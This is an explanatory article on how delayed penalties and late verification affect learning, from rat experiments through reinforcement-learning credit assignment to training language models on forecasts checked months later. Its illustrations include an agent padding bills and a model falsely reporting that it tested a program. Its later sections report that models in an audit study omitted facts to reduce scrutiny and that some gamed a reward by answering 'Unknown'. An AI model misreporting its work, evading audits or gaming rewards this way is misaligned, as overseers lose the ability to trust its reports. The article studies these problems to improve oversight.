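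## How does a learner connect a late result to the act that caused it?

Publishing the true audit rate helps reporters who misjudge how often checks happen, but not a clerk who receives a penalty and cannot tell which entry from two years of records it was for. Computer scientists use the term credit assignment for the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later reward or penalty. The problem is harder for animals and software than for people, because someone can usually tell a person what the penalty was for.

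### Seconds matter to rats

In *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting*, Liley, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) let 20 rats choose between two levers. One delivered a single food pellet, and the other delivered three pellets and a mild electric shock to the feet. The food always came immediately, but the shock came after 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 seconds, and in a final block there was no shock.

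Male rats chose the punished lever 18 percent of the time when the shock was immediate, 79 percent when it came after 16 seconds and 83 percent when there was no shock. The figures for females were 9, 42 and 45 percent. The 16-second delay therefore removed at least nine tenths of the shock's effect on both sexes.

The delays always grew longer during a session, so their order could explain some of this change. Solinas, Lardeux and colleagues (2024), in *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior*, avoided that problem by keeping the delay fixed within each session and giving two groups of rats the delays in different orders. Their 48 rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets, and each press also brought a shock that grew longer as the rat kept pressing. The rats pressed about 22 times per session when the shock was immediate, 48 times when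 it came 6 seconds late and 51 times when it came 12 seconds late. The total electrical charge they accepted rose about eightfold. A 3-second delay made no significant difference on average, although it did affect the half of the rats that tolerated immediate shocks best.

The rats apparently knew which lever led to the late shock and pressed it anyway for the extra food. Liley and colleagues measured movement, because rats tend to freeze when they expect a shock, and found that the rats moved less after pressing the punished lever than after pressing the safe one. At least part of the effect is therefore due to discounting, at a rate far higher than any measured in people, rather than a failure to learn.

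Older experiments point more towards learning. Moffitt (1982), in *Relevance to Delinquency/Deterrence of the Learning Theory Model of Punishment*, reviewed them for what they might imply about young offenders. In animals, the effect of a punishment fell rapidly as the delay grew from zero to five seconds. With longer delays, immediate and late punishment worked equally well for the first hour. After that, the animals punished late went back to the punished behaviour, often completely, while those punished immediately did not. Perhaps any shock makes an animal cautious for a while, but only a shock it connects with a particular act has a lasting effect on that act. Experiments with children, including one by Walters in 1964, also found that delay weakened punishment.

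Moffitt describes a further problem, which is that the learner does other things between the act and its result. A boy steals a car, enjoys driving it, turns into a busy street where the police stop him, cooperates with the officer and later pays a fine. The fun came right after the theft, while the act closest in time to the fine was cooperating. A learner that went by timing alone would become less cooperative and avoid busy streets, but would keep stealing cars. Similarly, a contractor that hands over its records and then pays a penalty could learn to withhold them.

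### Bridging the gap

A signal that lasts through the delay can restore some of the punishment's lost effect. When Liley and colleagues added a light that stayed on from the press of the punished lever until the shock, male and female rats both chose that lever less. The rats had already practiced for weeks without the light, so the additional training may explain some of the improvement. Rats chose the punished lever less at every delay with the light, but longer delays still reduced the shock's effect no less than before.

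People can use words to connect a late result to the act that caused it. Moffitt reports a suggestion by the psychologist Justin Aronfreed that an adult who punishes a child late should describe the act while punishing, so that the child associates the description with the unpleasantness. When the child later thinks of repeating the act, the description comes to mind and brings the unpleasantness with it. In several experiments, delayed punishment worked better when the experimenter told the children beforehand, clearly and firmly, that it would follow. Moffitt therefore proposed that police officers and judges state the offence and its connection with the penalty when they impose it, although nobody had tested this on young offenders.

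Adults may need only a little help to connect a late result to its cause. In *When punishment strikes late*, group members could punish one another for contributing too little, but each punishment took effect five periods later. The delayed punishment still made people cooperate, but it was worth its cost only when the experimenters made its link to the earlier contribution obvious. In *A cognitive pathway to punishment insensitivity*, 167 people played a computer game in which one of two profitable actions could also set off a warning signal and a loss. Varying the time between the action and the signal did not significantly change how well they avoided the loss.

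These results fit the Czech speeding tickets, which identified the offence and worked even after three months. A learning program, however, usually receives only a number and has to work out which of its actions the number depends on.

### What a learning program adds up

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it observes its situation (the state), chooses an action and receives a reward, which is often zero and may be negative. A complete run from start to finish is an episode. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the return from step t as the sum of all later rewards, each shrunk by the training discount γ once for every step of delay:

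G(t) = r(t) + γ × r(t+1) + γ² × r(t+2) + …

Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise its average return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 percent of its value, and one 1,000 steps away for 0.004 percent. A reward shrinks to about 37 percent of its value after 1/(1 − γ) steps, a number called the effective horizon. It is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999.

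Suppose an agent gains 10 by padding a bill and is certain to receive a penalty 1,000 steps later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the penalty has to be about 230,000 to cancel the gain. A computer might run those 1,000 steps in a minute, and no human reporter in the earlier studies discounted a penalty nearly this steeply over so short a delay.

Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value*, explain why designers seldom set γ to one, which would keep rewards from shrinking with delay. The return from an action includes every reward that follows it, whether or not the action affected that reward. Discounting removes most of the distant rewards from the sum, which makes the return less noisy. Unlike a person's discount factor, γ is therefore largely a way to reduce noise, and ignoring late penalties is a side effect.

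### A chain of five steps

Even with γ = 1, some algorithms are slow to pass a late penalty back to the act that caused it. For example, an agent might go through the same five steps every time. It files a padded bill in the first step, the next three are routine, and it loses 100 after the fifth. The agent keeps an estimate of each step's value, which is the return it can expect from that step onwards, and every estimate starts at zero.

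Temporal-difference learning corrects each estimate by looking one step ahead. After each step, the algorithm moves the old value V(now) towards the reward it has just received plus the value of the next step:

V(now) ← V(now) + η × [r + γ × V(next) − V(now)].

The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves. With η = 1, the update replaces the old estimate entirely. The table shows the values after each episode if the algorithm makes corrections as it goes.

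| Episodes completed | Padded bill | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 4 | 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 5 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

In the first episode, only the fifth step's estimated value changes, because only that step is directly followed by the penalty. The fourth step's value can't change until the second episode, when the fifth step's value is no longer zero. The penalty's effect moves back one step per episode, so through the first four episodes the agent's estimates give it no reason to stop padding.

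Real algorithms use smaller learning rates, because a single result may be due to luck. With η = 0.1, the value of the last step gets halfway to −100 after 7 episodes, but the value of the padded bill takes 47 episodes in the chain of five steps and 97 in a chain of ten. The problem gets much worse if the algorithm weights everything it has seen equally, a natural way to average out noise, because the early zeros stay in the average. The padded bill then needs 57 episodes in the chain of five steps and more than 8,000 in the chain of ten. *RUDDER*, by Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, proves that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs to correct such errors grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay.

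Eligibility traces speed this up. The algorithm marks every step it visits, multiplies the mark by γ × λ at each later step, and applies each correction to all marked steps in proportion to the mark's remaining size. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, the padded bill receives 66 percent of the correction in the first episode, because four steps separate it from the penalty. After 100 steps, less than 0.003 percent of the mark remains, so such a trace helps only with fairly short delays.

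Setting λ to one stops the fading. The learner then updates its estimate for each step using the whole return that followed it, as in Monte Carlo learning, which waits until the episode ends and uses the total. The padded bill gets the full −100 the first time, however many steps separate the bill from the penalty.

### Noise from everything in between

The total also includes everything else that happened. Suppose 1,000 unrelated steps separate the bill from the penalty, and each brings a random gain or loss with a standard deviation of 5. Their sum has a standard deviation of about 158, which is larger than the penalty. For a difference of 100 between padded and honest bills to be twice its standard error, the agent needs about 20 episodes of each kind. If an audit happens only one time in ten, the average difference falls to 10 and the agent needs about 2,000 of each.

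A low audit probability therefore does more harm to learning from experience than to planning by someone who already knows the rules. For the planner, a penalty ten times as large can make up for cutting p from 1 to 0.1. A learner that has to discover the rules from noisy totals needs about a hundred times as many examples if the penalty stays the same. A larger penalty helps the learner too, but when audits are rare, the penalty itself adds noise.

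Policy gradients are a widely used family of methods that make each action more or less likely depending on the return that followed it. Hung and colleagues show that when the unrelated rewards vary a lot, the signal-to-noise ratio for these methods is inversely proportional to the variance of those rewards. Averaging over more episodes raises the ratio in proportion, but each episode takes time and computing. More steps usually lower the ratio because they bring more variance, though a thousand steps without any rewards would add no noise of this kind.

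### Temporal Value Transport

Hung and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind built tasks to separate the effect of delay from that of noise. In one, an agent starts in a simulated maze of two rooms with a coloured square on a wall. Finding the square brings no reward. The agent then spends 30 seconds, or about 450 steps, collecting apples in another room. Finally, it sees four coloured squares and earns a reward if it goes to the one that matches the first. To do well, it has to learn to look for the square at the start, although the reward for doing so comes only after the apples.

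When the apples were worth nothing, agents with a long enough horizon learned to do this. When each apple was worth one point, they learned more slowly. When each was worth five points and the total varied by about 25 points, all the ordinary agents failed, although the delay was the same in all three versions.

Memory was not the obstacle, because an agent with a suitable memory solved an easier version in which it started out facing the square instead of having to search for it. The agent needed a horizon of only 25 steps, and it took about as many episodes to learn with a 60-second gap as with no gap. Remembering an early event is evidently easier for such an agent than learning that an early action was worth taking.

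Temporal Value Transport uses the memory to solve the harder problem. The agent stores a record of every step and looks up old records to predict its coming reward. If it draws strongly on the record of an early step, the algorithm multiplies the agent's current prediction by 0.9 and by the strength of the lookup, then adds the result to the reward of that early step. This calculation skips the 450 steps with apples. With it, the agent learned to search for the square despite the valuable apples, and it learned faster than ordinary agents did when the apples were worthless.

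The method also works when every outcome is a loss. In another task, the agent lost 1 at the end if it had picked up a red key, 10 if it had picked up a blue key, and 20 if it had picked up neither. It learned to pick up the red key. A reporter who can only reduce a later penalty is in the same situation.

Hung and colleagues call their algorithm heuristic. It can transport value to a step that the agent recalled but that had no influence on the outcome, and on one of a set of ordinary tasks the agent did slightly worse with the algorithm than without it. The agent also has to take the right action by chance a few times before it has anything useful to recall. An agent that never files an honest bill during training would have no record of one to reward.

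### Redistributing the return

RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues developed, moves a delayed reward back to the earlier steps that contributed to it. A neural network learns from completed episodes to predict the total return at each step. Each step then receives as its reward the change it caused in that prediction.

In the billing example, suppose an agent pads half its bills, an audit finds a padded one with probability 0.1, and the penalty is 100. If we ignore the gain of 10, the best prediction of the penalty before the agent files is −5. Filing a padded bill lowers the prediction to −10, so the act of filing immediately receives the change, −5. Filing an honest bill raises the prediction to 0 and receives +5. The two differ by 10, which equals p × F.

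When an audit finds the padding, perhaps hundreds of steps later, the prediction drops from −10 to −100, and that later step receives −90. If the audit never comes, the prediction rises to 0 and the later step receives +10. This assigns the effect of chance to the later step and penalizes the padding only for the risk it created. An agent that learned from whole-episode totals would receive 0 nine times out of ten and −100 once, so it would need many bills to average out the difference.

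Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward in this way leaves the best behaviour unchanged, because the total for each episode stays the same. That holds even for a poor redistribution, which only makes learning slower. They note that Temporal Value Transport lacks this guarantee. But they do not prove that an agent trained with RUDDER always finds the best behaviour.

An early version of the paper *RUDDER* (2018) compares average learning times over 100 trials of an artificial task. Q-learning is a form of temporal-difference learning.

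| Method | Delay of 10 | Delay of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 3,520 | 3,850 |
| Whole-episode returns | 10,921 | 50,464 |
| Q-learning | 66,141 | 383,422 |

The longer delay hardly affected RUDDER, but whole-episode learning took almost five times as long and Q-learning almost six. Q-learning's learning time grew steeply over this range, though much more slowly than exponentially. RUDDER also raised scores on Atari video games, most clearly in games with late rewards.

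A letter announcing a penalty predicts the penalty perfectly, so if the prediction network receives the whole episode, it may base its prediction on the letter and give no weight to the bill. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away, and they reduce it by giving the network only what changed from one step to the next. The network then has to account for the bill's contribution when the bill is filed.

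### Since 2019

Later methods mostly differ in how they divide the return. In *Sequence Modeling of Temporal Credit Assignment for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2019) used a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to split one final reward over the steps of simulated robot tasks. They did this because a single reward at the end gives every step the same or nearly the same signal, so detecting the influence of one action takes a huge number of episodes. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes a simpler approach that gives every step an equal share and another that fits the return using random samples of steps.

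The problem is still open. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *SpikeCredit* that many divisions of credit are compatible with the same final result, so the result alone cannot show which is right. Their method adds clues from a simulated robot's movements. It greatly improved learning on four simulated robots that received only a final reward, and on one of them it did better than a standard agent that received rewards throughout. Simulated robots repeat similar movements many times, which probably makes it easier to tell which movements matter than to tell which steps matter in a long piece of office work.

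Language-model agents face the same difficulty on tasks that take dozens or hundreds of actions, such as searching the web or editing a program. A common training method has the model attempt a task several times, grades each attempt once at the end, and makes everything in the better attempts more likely. If a successful attempt contains a false statement that the grader missed, training reinforces that statement along with the useful work.

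Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use the same grades to assess individual actions. Different attempts at a task often pass through the same situation, such as the same web page. Their method finds these situations and compares what followed from the different actions taken in them. Agents trained this way succeeded more often in a simulated household and a simulated online shop than agents trained with one grade per attempt. The method needs situations to recur, which is less likely when every report concerns a different question.

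### When each result belongs to one decision

Delay is much easier to handle mathematically when each result depends on a single action, rather than on a long chain of actions as in the cases so far. This happens in a bandit problem, named after slot machines, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options. Mathematicians measure the learner's performance by regret, which is how much worse it does than if it had always picked the best single option.

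*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyses learning when results come late but the learner knows which choice each one belongs to. The effect of the delay depends on whether the options stay the same over time.

If each option's results come from a fixed distribution, delay adds to the regret. Suppose a program chooses between honest and padded bills, padding costs it an average of 5 more per bill after penalties, and each result arrives 100 bills late. While waiting, it may file up to about 100 padded bills that it would have avoided with prompt results. Those bills cost it roughly 500 in total, whether it files a thousand bills or a million.

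If the results can change in any way over time, delay multiplies the regret. This can happen when auditors keep changing what they look for, or when the learner is an auditor and firms adapt to its methods. A simple solution is to run 101 copies of the learning algorithm in turn, so that each copy has its last result before it chooses again. But each copy then learns from only one bill in 101. Since regret typically grows with the square root of the number of decisions, the total regret across all copies is about ten times (√101) what it would be without delay.

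Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2016), in *Delay and Cooperation in Nonstochastic Bandits*, showed that a learner with K options, a delay of d and n decisions can keep regret to about √((K + d) × n), apart from a logarithmic factor, compared with √(K × (d + 1) × n) from running separate copies of the learner. With ten options, a delay of 100 then multiplies regret by about 3.3 instead of about 10. Regret still grows with the delay, but only as fast as the delay's square root.

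These results assume that every late result comes with a label. Pike-Burke and colleagues (2018), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, removed the labels, so the learner sees only the sum of whatever arrives in each round. For options that stay the same, delay still only adds to the regret, provided the learner knows roughly how long results take on average. The learner does this by repeating one option for a long stretch, so most of what arrives comes from that option. A firm could in principle do the same by billing one way for several years and then another. In practice it would rarely have the patience, and its circumstances would change in that time.

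### Steps and calendar time

The training discount γ applies at each step, regardless of how much time passes. If an agent files a bill, stops, and resumes two years later when the audit result arrives, only one step has passed, so at γ = 0.99 the penalty keeps 99 percent of its value. If the agent instead performs 1,000 other actions in the minute before the penalty, the penalty keeps 0.004 percent of its value. Noise also comes from the rewards received in between, not from the passing of time.

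A learner normally takes many other actions during a long delay, but a record can link the late result to the act that caused it. For example, the operator of a billing program can number each bill and store it with the information the program had when it wrote the bill. When the audit result arrives, the operator enters the penalty as the reward for that bill and trains the program on the stored case. The calculation leaves out bills filed in the meantime, so they neither shrink the penalty nor add noise to it.

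Such a record helps people learn which act caused a late result, but it doesn't stop them from discounting a delayed penalty. In software, the designer controls both the learning and the discounting, because the program has no discount rate except the one in its training algorithm. If the operator attaches the late penalty to the right bill at full value, a two-year delay need not weaken it.

The record has to survive until the check and be detailed enough to trace the error. If the program produced the bill in 40 steps, a label on the bill doesn't show which step introduced the false figure. Searching 40 steps is still much easier than searching two years of work, and it gets easier if the auditor identifies the false line and the operator has kept the intermediate steps. Records help much less when a consequence has no label, as with a gradual loss of business.

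Even with perfect records, the learner keeps reporting while it waits for verification. In the bandit results, the resulting loss depends on how many decisions the learner makes during the delay. A program that answers 1,000 questions a day gives 730,000 more answers during a two-year delay, and any dishonest habit it has learned may affect all of them.

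## What happens when a language model's answer can be checked only months later?

On 1 June, someone asks a language model how likely regulators are to approve a certain drug within 180 days, and the model answers 80 percent. Nobody can check this forecast until late November. By then the developer has probably released newer models, and the old one has answered millions of other questions. The developer can still train on the outcome if it has kept the question, the answer and whatever the model looked up before answering.

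*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works this way with a delay of one day. At 20:00 each day, the system posed 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. A small language model searched the web and gave a probability for each, and the system stored the whole attempt. At 20:30 the next day, the system looked up the outcomes, filled in the rewards and trained the model on the completed records. Over eight days, three models became more accurate and better calibrated, meaning their probabilities came closer to how often the events happened.

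The reward was the negative Brier score, or minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). A forecast of 80 percent for the drug gets −0.04 if regulators approve it and −0.64 if they don't. This rule favours honesty. If the model's best estimate is 60 percent, it gets −0.24 on average by saying 60 and −0.28 by saying 80. The delay doesn't change these numbers, because the reward is stored at full value, without the training discount γ.

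Even with a one-day delay, the system could not retrieve an outcome in time for an average of 35.65 percent of the questions, because sources published late or events were postponed or cancelled. In the terms used earlier, S(T) was about 0.64 after one day. Han and colleagues discarded these questions, which they note wastes useful feedback, and they leave longer delays as an open problem.

With a 180-day delay, eight rounds of forecasting, checking and correcting would take almost four years instead of eight days. The developer could start new questions daily and get results every day after the first six months, but each result would reflect how the model behaved half a year earlier. Results may also be scarce if people have to check the answers. One of the forecasting experiments below used about 110,000 questions. At 1,000 expert checks a month, grading that many answers would take more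 than nine years.

The model keeps answering questions before its earlier answers can be checked. At a million answers a day, it gives 180 million in the 180 days before the first check. If 1 percent of them share the same fault, that makes 1.8 million faulty answers, some of which an immediate check could have prevented.

### Old answers and a new model

Common training methods assume that a model learns from answers it has just written. If the model has changed since writing them, training may encourage or discourage answers that the current model would rarely write.

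The standard correction weights the verdict on each stored answer by the importance ratio, which is the probability that the current model would give that answer divided by the probability that the old model would give it. Suppose the old model called approval "certain" in half of its answers, and the current model does so in a tenth. The ratio for those answers is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so training counts their verdicts one fifth as much. With these weights, the old answers give the right average for the current model.

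That average can be extremely noisy, however. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The ratio is therefore also a product:

w = new(token 1)/old(token 1) × new(token 2)/old(token 2) × …

If the current model makes every token in a 1,000-token answer 1 percent more likely than the old model did, the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. If every token is 1 percent less likely, the ratio is about 0.00004. Small changes in the model can therefore let a few answers dominate an update that weights answers by this ratio.

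Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, measure this problem with the effective sample size,

(w₁ + w₂ + …)² / (w₁² + w₂² + …),

which equals the number of answers if all have the same weight. Four answers with weights of 10, 1, 1 and 1 count as only 1.6. Length makes the loss much worse. If the ratio for each token varies independently by about 5 percent, a large batch of 100-token answers is worth about 78 percent as many fresh ones, but a batch of 1,000-token answers only about 8 percent. A forecast with a page or two of reasoning easily reaches 1,000 tokens.

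Evidence on how much staleness a model can tolerate comes from asynchronous training, in which some computers keep writing answers while others update the model. This saves time because updates don't have to wait for the slowest answer, but the answers are slightly out of date when training uses them. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up while the model is writing an answer from the staleness that builds up while the finished answer waits in a pool. Late verification lengthens only the wait in the pool, possibly by months.

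Without special corrections, training can become unstable even when the answers are only a few updates old. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using answers up to ten updates old. The effective sample size collapsed, and the model's reward and test accuracy then dropped abruptly, even though the researchers had capped extreme ratios. Their remedy, which includes taking smaller steps when the effective sample size is low, kept training stable with answers up to 128 updates old. *GAC* (2026) describes another correction. Training with this correction and a lag of 16 updates produced an average accuracy of 53.7 percent on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8 percent for training on fresh answers. At a lag of 32, uncorrected training collapsed.

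How much lag training can tolerate depends partly on the learning rate. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that the highest stable learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between refreshes of the model that writes the answers, so doubling the interval requires about half the learning rate. They also warn that a lower rate may only postpone a collapse, so a long period of rising rewards does not prove that training is stable.

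Stale answers still contain useful information. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the failures to updates in which a poor grade further lowers the probability of tokens that the current model has already become much less likely to write. Late penalties could easily produce such updates. If a model has already stopped making a false claim, a penalty for that claim corrects little and may destabilise the model. A developer could leave such penalties out of training.

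All these lags are far shorter than six months. If a developer updates a model every ten minutes, 128 updates take less than a day, while 180 days allow about 26,000. But staleness depends on how much the model has changed, not how much time has passed, so a developer who saved the old model could return to it after 180 days and apply the verdicts as if they had arrived immediately. This would improve a model that the developer may be about to withdraw.

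### How long does a model stay in service?

Developers announce in advance when they will withdraw a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists dates for several Claude models, and the software company Make's notice to its customers, *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026*, covers Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. OpenAI (2026) gives the date GPT-5 left the ChatGPT app, and OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* does the same for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's email to developers, *Deprecation notice*, covers specialised models, mainly for audio and search.

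| Model | Date of version | Withdrawal date | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 (ChatGPT only) | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 months |
| GPT-5 (ChatGPT only) | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 months |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | October 2024 | February 2026 | 16 months |
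| OpenAI's specialised models | December 2024 to March 2025 | July 2026 | 16 to 19 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 months |

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 remained available to software developers after leaving ChatGPT, so their full service lives are longer than the table shows. A verdict that takes two years would come too late for every other model in the table except Claude Haiku 3. Even with a delay of 180 days, half of the verdicts would arrive after the model's withdrawal if it was in service for 12 months and gave the same number of answers each day.

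Even a verdict that arrives in time rarely changes the model that gave the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the vast majority of developers leave a version unchanged after releasing it. They therefore usually use a late verdict to train the next version, which may appear soon. For example, endoflife.date lists GPT-6.1 Sol as released on 29 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, seven weeks later.

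A penalty that falls on a successor would do little to deter a human reporter. But a penalty in training works by changing the model's behaviour, so it doesn't have to deter the old model. If the successor has inherited the habit that produced the false answer, the developer needs to correct the successor.

The old answer is less useful because two separately trained models may give very different probabilities to the same text, which makes the importance ratio too noisy to rely on. The developer can instead keep the question and discard the answer. The successor then writes its own forecast for the drug, without seeing anything published after 1 June, and gets its reward at once because the outcome is already known.

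This works for forecasts because a single outcome can be used to grade any number of them. It doesn't work as well when a model reports on its own conduct. Suppose a model reports that it tested a program, and an audit months later finds that it did not. A successor that repeats the task may or may not run the test, and the earlier audit can't show which, so someone has to check the new report separately.

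### Training on questions that have already resolved

For forecasts, the developer can use any question with a known outcome, not just an old model's questions, as long as the model being trained knows nothing about the outcome. A model's knowledge stops at some date, so it can practise on later events as if they were still in the future. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) chose this approach in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* because waiting for events is "too slow" for training.

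In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved questions from the betting site Polymarket and 100,000 generated by software. For each Polymarket question, they picked a random date from the period when betting was open and showed the model only news headlines from before that date. They then tested it on 1,265 later questions. Lower is better in both columns of the table, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent has a Brier score of 0.25.

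| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model beat o1, which was probably ten to a hundred times larger, but the betting market did much better than both. The trained model's result combines seven forecasts per question. A version trained only on the 10,000 Polymarket questions, without combining forecasts, scored 0.199, hardly better than o1.

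The way the training algorithm scaled rewards affected how honestly the model reported its uncertainty. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that compares several attempts at each question, divides their rewards by the spread among them. This penalises a huge error little more than a small one, so extreme forecasts become less risky. With the division, 39 percent of forecasts were within 10 percentage points of 0 or 100, compared with 8 percent without it. In one case, the model gave a probability of zero to something it had just described only as very improbable. A developer who saw this overconfidence in a system whose forecasts are checked much later might blame the delay, but here every forecast could be checked immediately.

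Chandak and colleagues used software to turn about 248,000 news articles into some 52,000 questions with short answers, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. After training on these questions, a model with 8 billion parameters had a better Brier score on 302 later questions than an open model with 120 billion parameters, although some larger models named the right answer more often.

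In these experiments, the model had to give an answer and its confidence in it. When the reward was a version of the Brier score alone, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40 percent of the time, because this carried little risk and an unlikely guess earned little even if it was right. Adding a reward for correct answers reduced this to about 4 percent without making the Brier score worse. Penalties for confident mistakes can evidently teach a model to give honest but not very useful answers that avoid commitment.

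Training on forecasts also improved calibration on three tests of factual knowledge and reasoning that didn't involve forecasting. This is encouraging because a model might learn to state its confidence honestly on questions that can be checked quickly, then do the same on questions that take years to check. But calibration is only one part of honesty, and these tests gave the model no reason to mislead anyone.

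The researchers supplied the news to the models above. In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), the model did its own searches during training, with filters to block anything published after the forecast date. Training on more than 2,100 resolved questions improved calibration by 30 to 40 percent and reduced the number of searches from 3.8 to 2.25 per attempt.

Using resolved questions avoids the wait only for fairly short forecasts. To train a model to forecast two years ahead, the developer needs one whose training data contains nothing about the last two years, which means either an old model or one deliberately trained on outdated text. New models' ordinary training data also includes the outcomes of old questions, so a collection of questions becomes less useful over time. For long forecasts, Chandak and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's answers were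 consistent with one another. If a model gives an event a 30 percent chance of happening by 2027 and a 20 percent chance by 2028, at least one answer must be wrong, and the developer can see this without waiting. Training on forecasts made the answers more consistent, although consistent forecasts can still all be wrong.

### When the answer leaks

A model that already knows the outcome of a question can earn a high reward for remembering it. Its training then doesn't improve its forecasts of events whose outcomes are still unknown. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this happens.

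The choice of questions can give the answer away. In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a developer used this as a resolved question in 2025, the answer had to be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one forecasting dataset and 10 percent in another gave away the answer in a similar way. Answers can leak even more often when software writes the questions from news articles. Over 40 percent of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected contained the answer, although they had instructed the software to avoid this. When they left the leaks in, training made the model worse at forecasting.

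Search engines can also reveal information about later events, even when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020 and got prominent pages about American politics, although the date became associated with politics only after the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. One of the pages had the wrong date. Others may have correct dates but rank highly only because of what happened later. Chandak and colleagues used archived news articles from at least a month before each outcome instead of live search.

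The knowledge inside the model is harder to control, because a developer's stated cutoff date is only approximate. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) gave two GPT-6 models only the question, event and end date of Polymarket bets. The models reported recalling the outcomes of most bets in the test period, and they were right in 97.9 and 98.8 percent of those cases. This recall may not have helped them much with the paper's main task, predicting prices an hour ahead, since their accuracy on that task did not fall for later bets, whose outcomes they recalled less often.

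Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't erase what it learned about them in training. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) therefore tests for this knowledge by giving a model only a date and asking about an outcome it could have learned only from later text. It also compares models from one family whose training data stop at different dates, to see whether they do better on outcomes their data could have contained.

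FutureWorld avoids leaked outcomes altogether by asking about events that haven't happened yet. A developer therefore has to choose between waiting for outcomes and guarding against leaks. Waiting a day is easy, but if the delay is two years, a developer may reasonably prefer questions that have already been resolved, even though some of their outcomes will leak.

### Telling the model that an audit will come

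Whoever writes the prompt can also tell a model that someone will audit its answer in six months. This is closer to general deterrence, since any effect has to come before the audit. The model doesn't learn from a penalty during the conversation, so its response depends on how earlier training shaped its reaction to such announcements.

Several studies have asked models to choose between sums of money at different times. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offered $1,000 immediately or larger sums after one to 60 months. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues used a standard questionnaire and found that models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than people's.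 If their rates are per day, as is usual for this questionnaire, a payment 180 days away keeps 56 to 77 percent of its value for the models and about 30 percent for people. The human rate is far higher than the corrected average of 33 percent a year reported earlier, probably in part because the questionnaire involves small sums.

These rates may not reflect stable preferences. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models' choices did not fit any normal pattern of discounting. In the study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, reasoning step by step before answering made one model more biased towards the present and a larger one more patient. The researchers also asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, when the money had to arrive within a few years. The model they studied most closely, which has 4 billion parameters, chose the larger sum about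 half the time even though it would arrive too late, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Only some of the leading commercial models chose sensibly at least 95 percent of the time.

A smaller model may therefore ignore the date of an audit. Even if a model does consider the date, its preference between imaginary payments is weak evidence about its honesty, because it never receives the money and has no reason to deceive anyone.

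In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, five commercial models were told how their reports would be audited, then chose from a menu of reports about which facts had influenced their answers. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of each report, the models almost always chose the one with the highest payoff. They told the truth if the audits did not depend on what they reported, and left everything out if doing so reduced scrutiny. When the prompt only described the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where it had the highest expected payoff.

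Telling a model only that its answer will be audited later may have little effect if the model doesn't work out the consequences. Listing the payoffs would make the incentive clearer, but whoever writes the list has to decide how much a penalty in six months should count. An experiment that used such a list would then reveal little about how much the model itself discounts delayed penalties.
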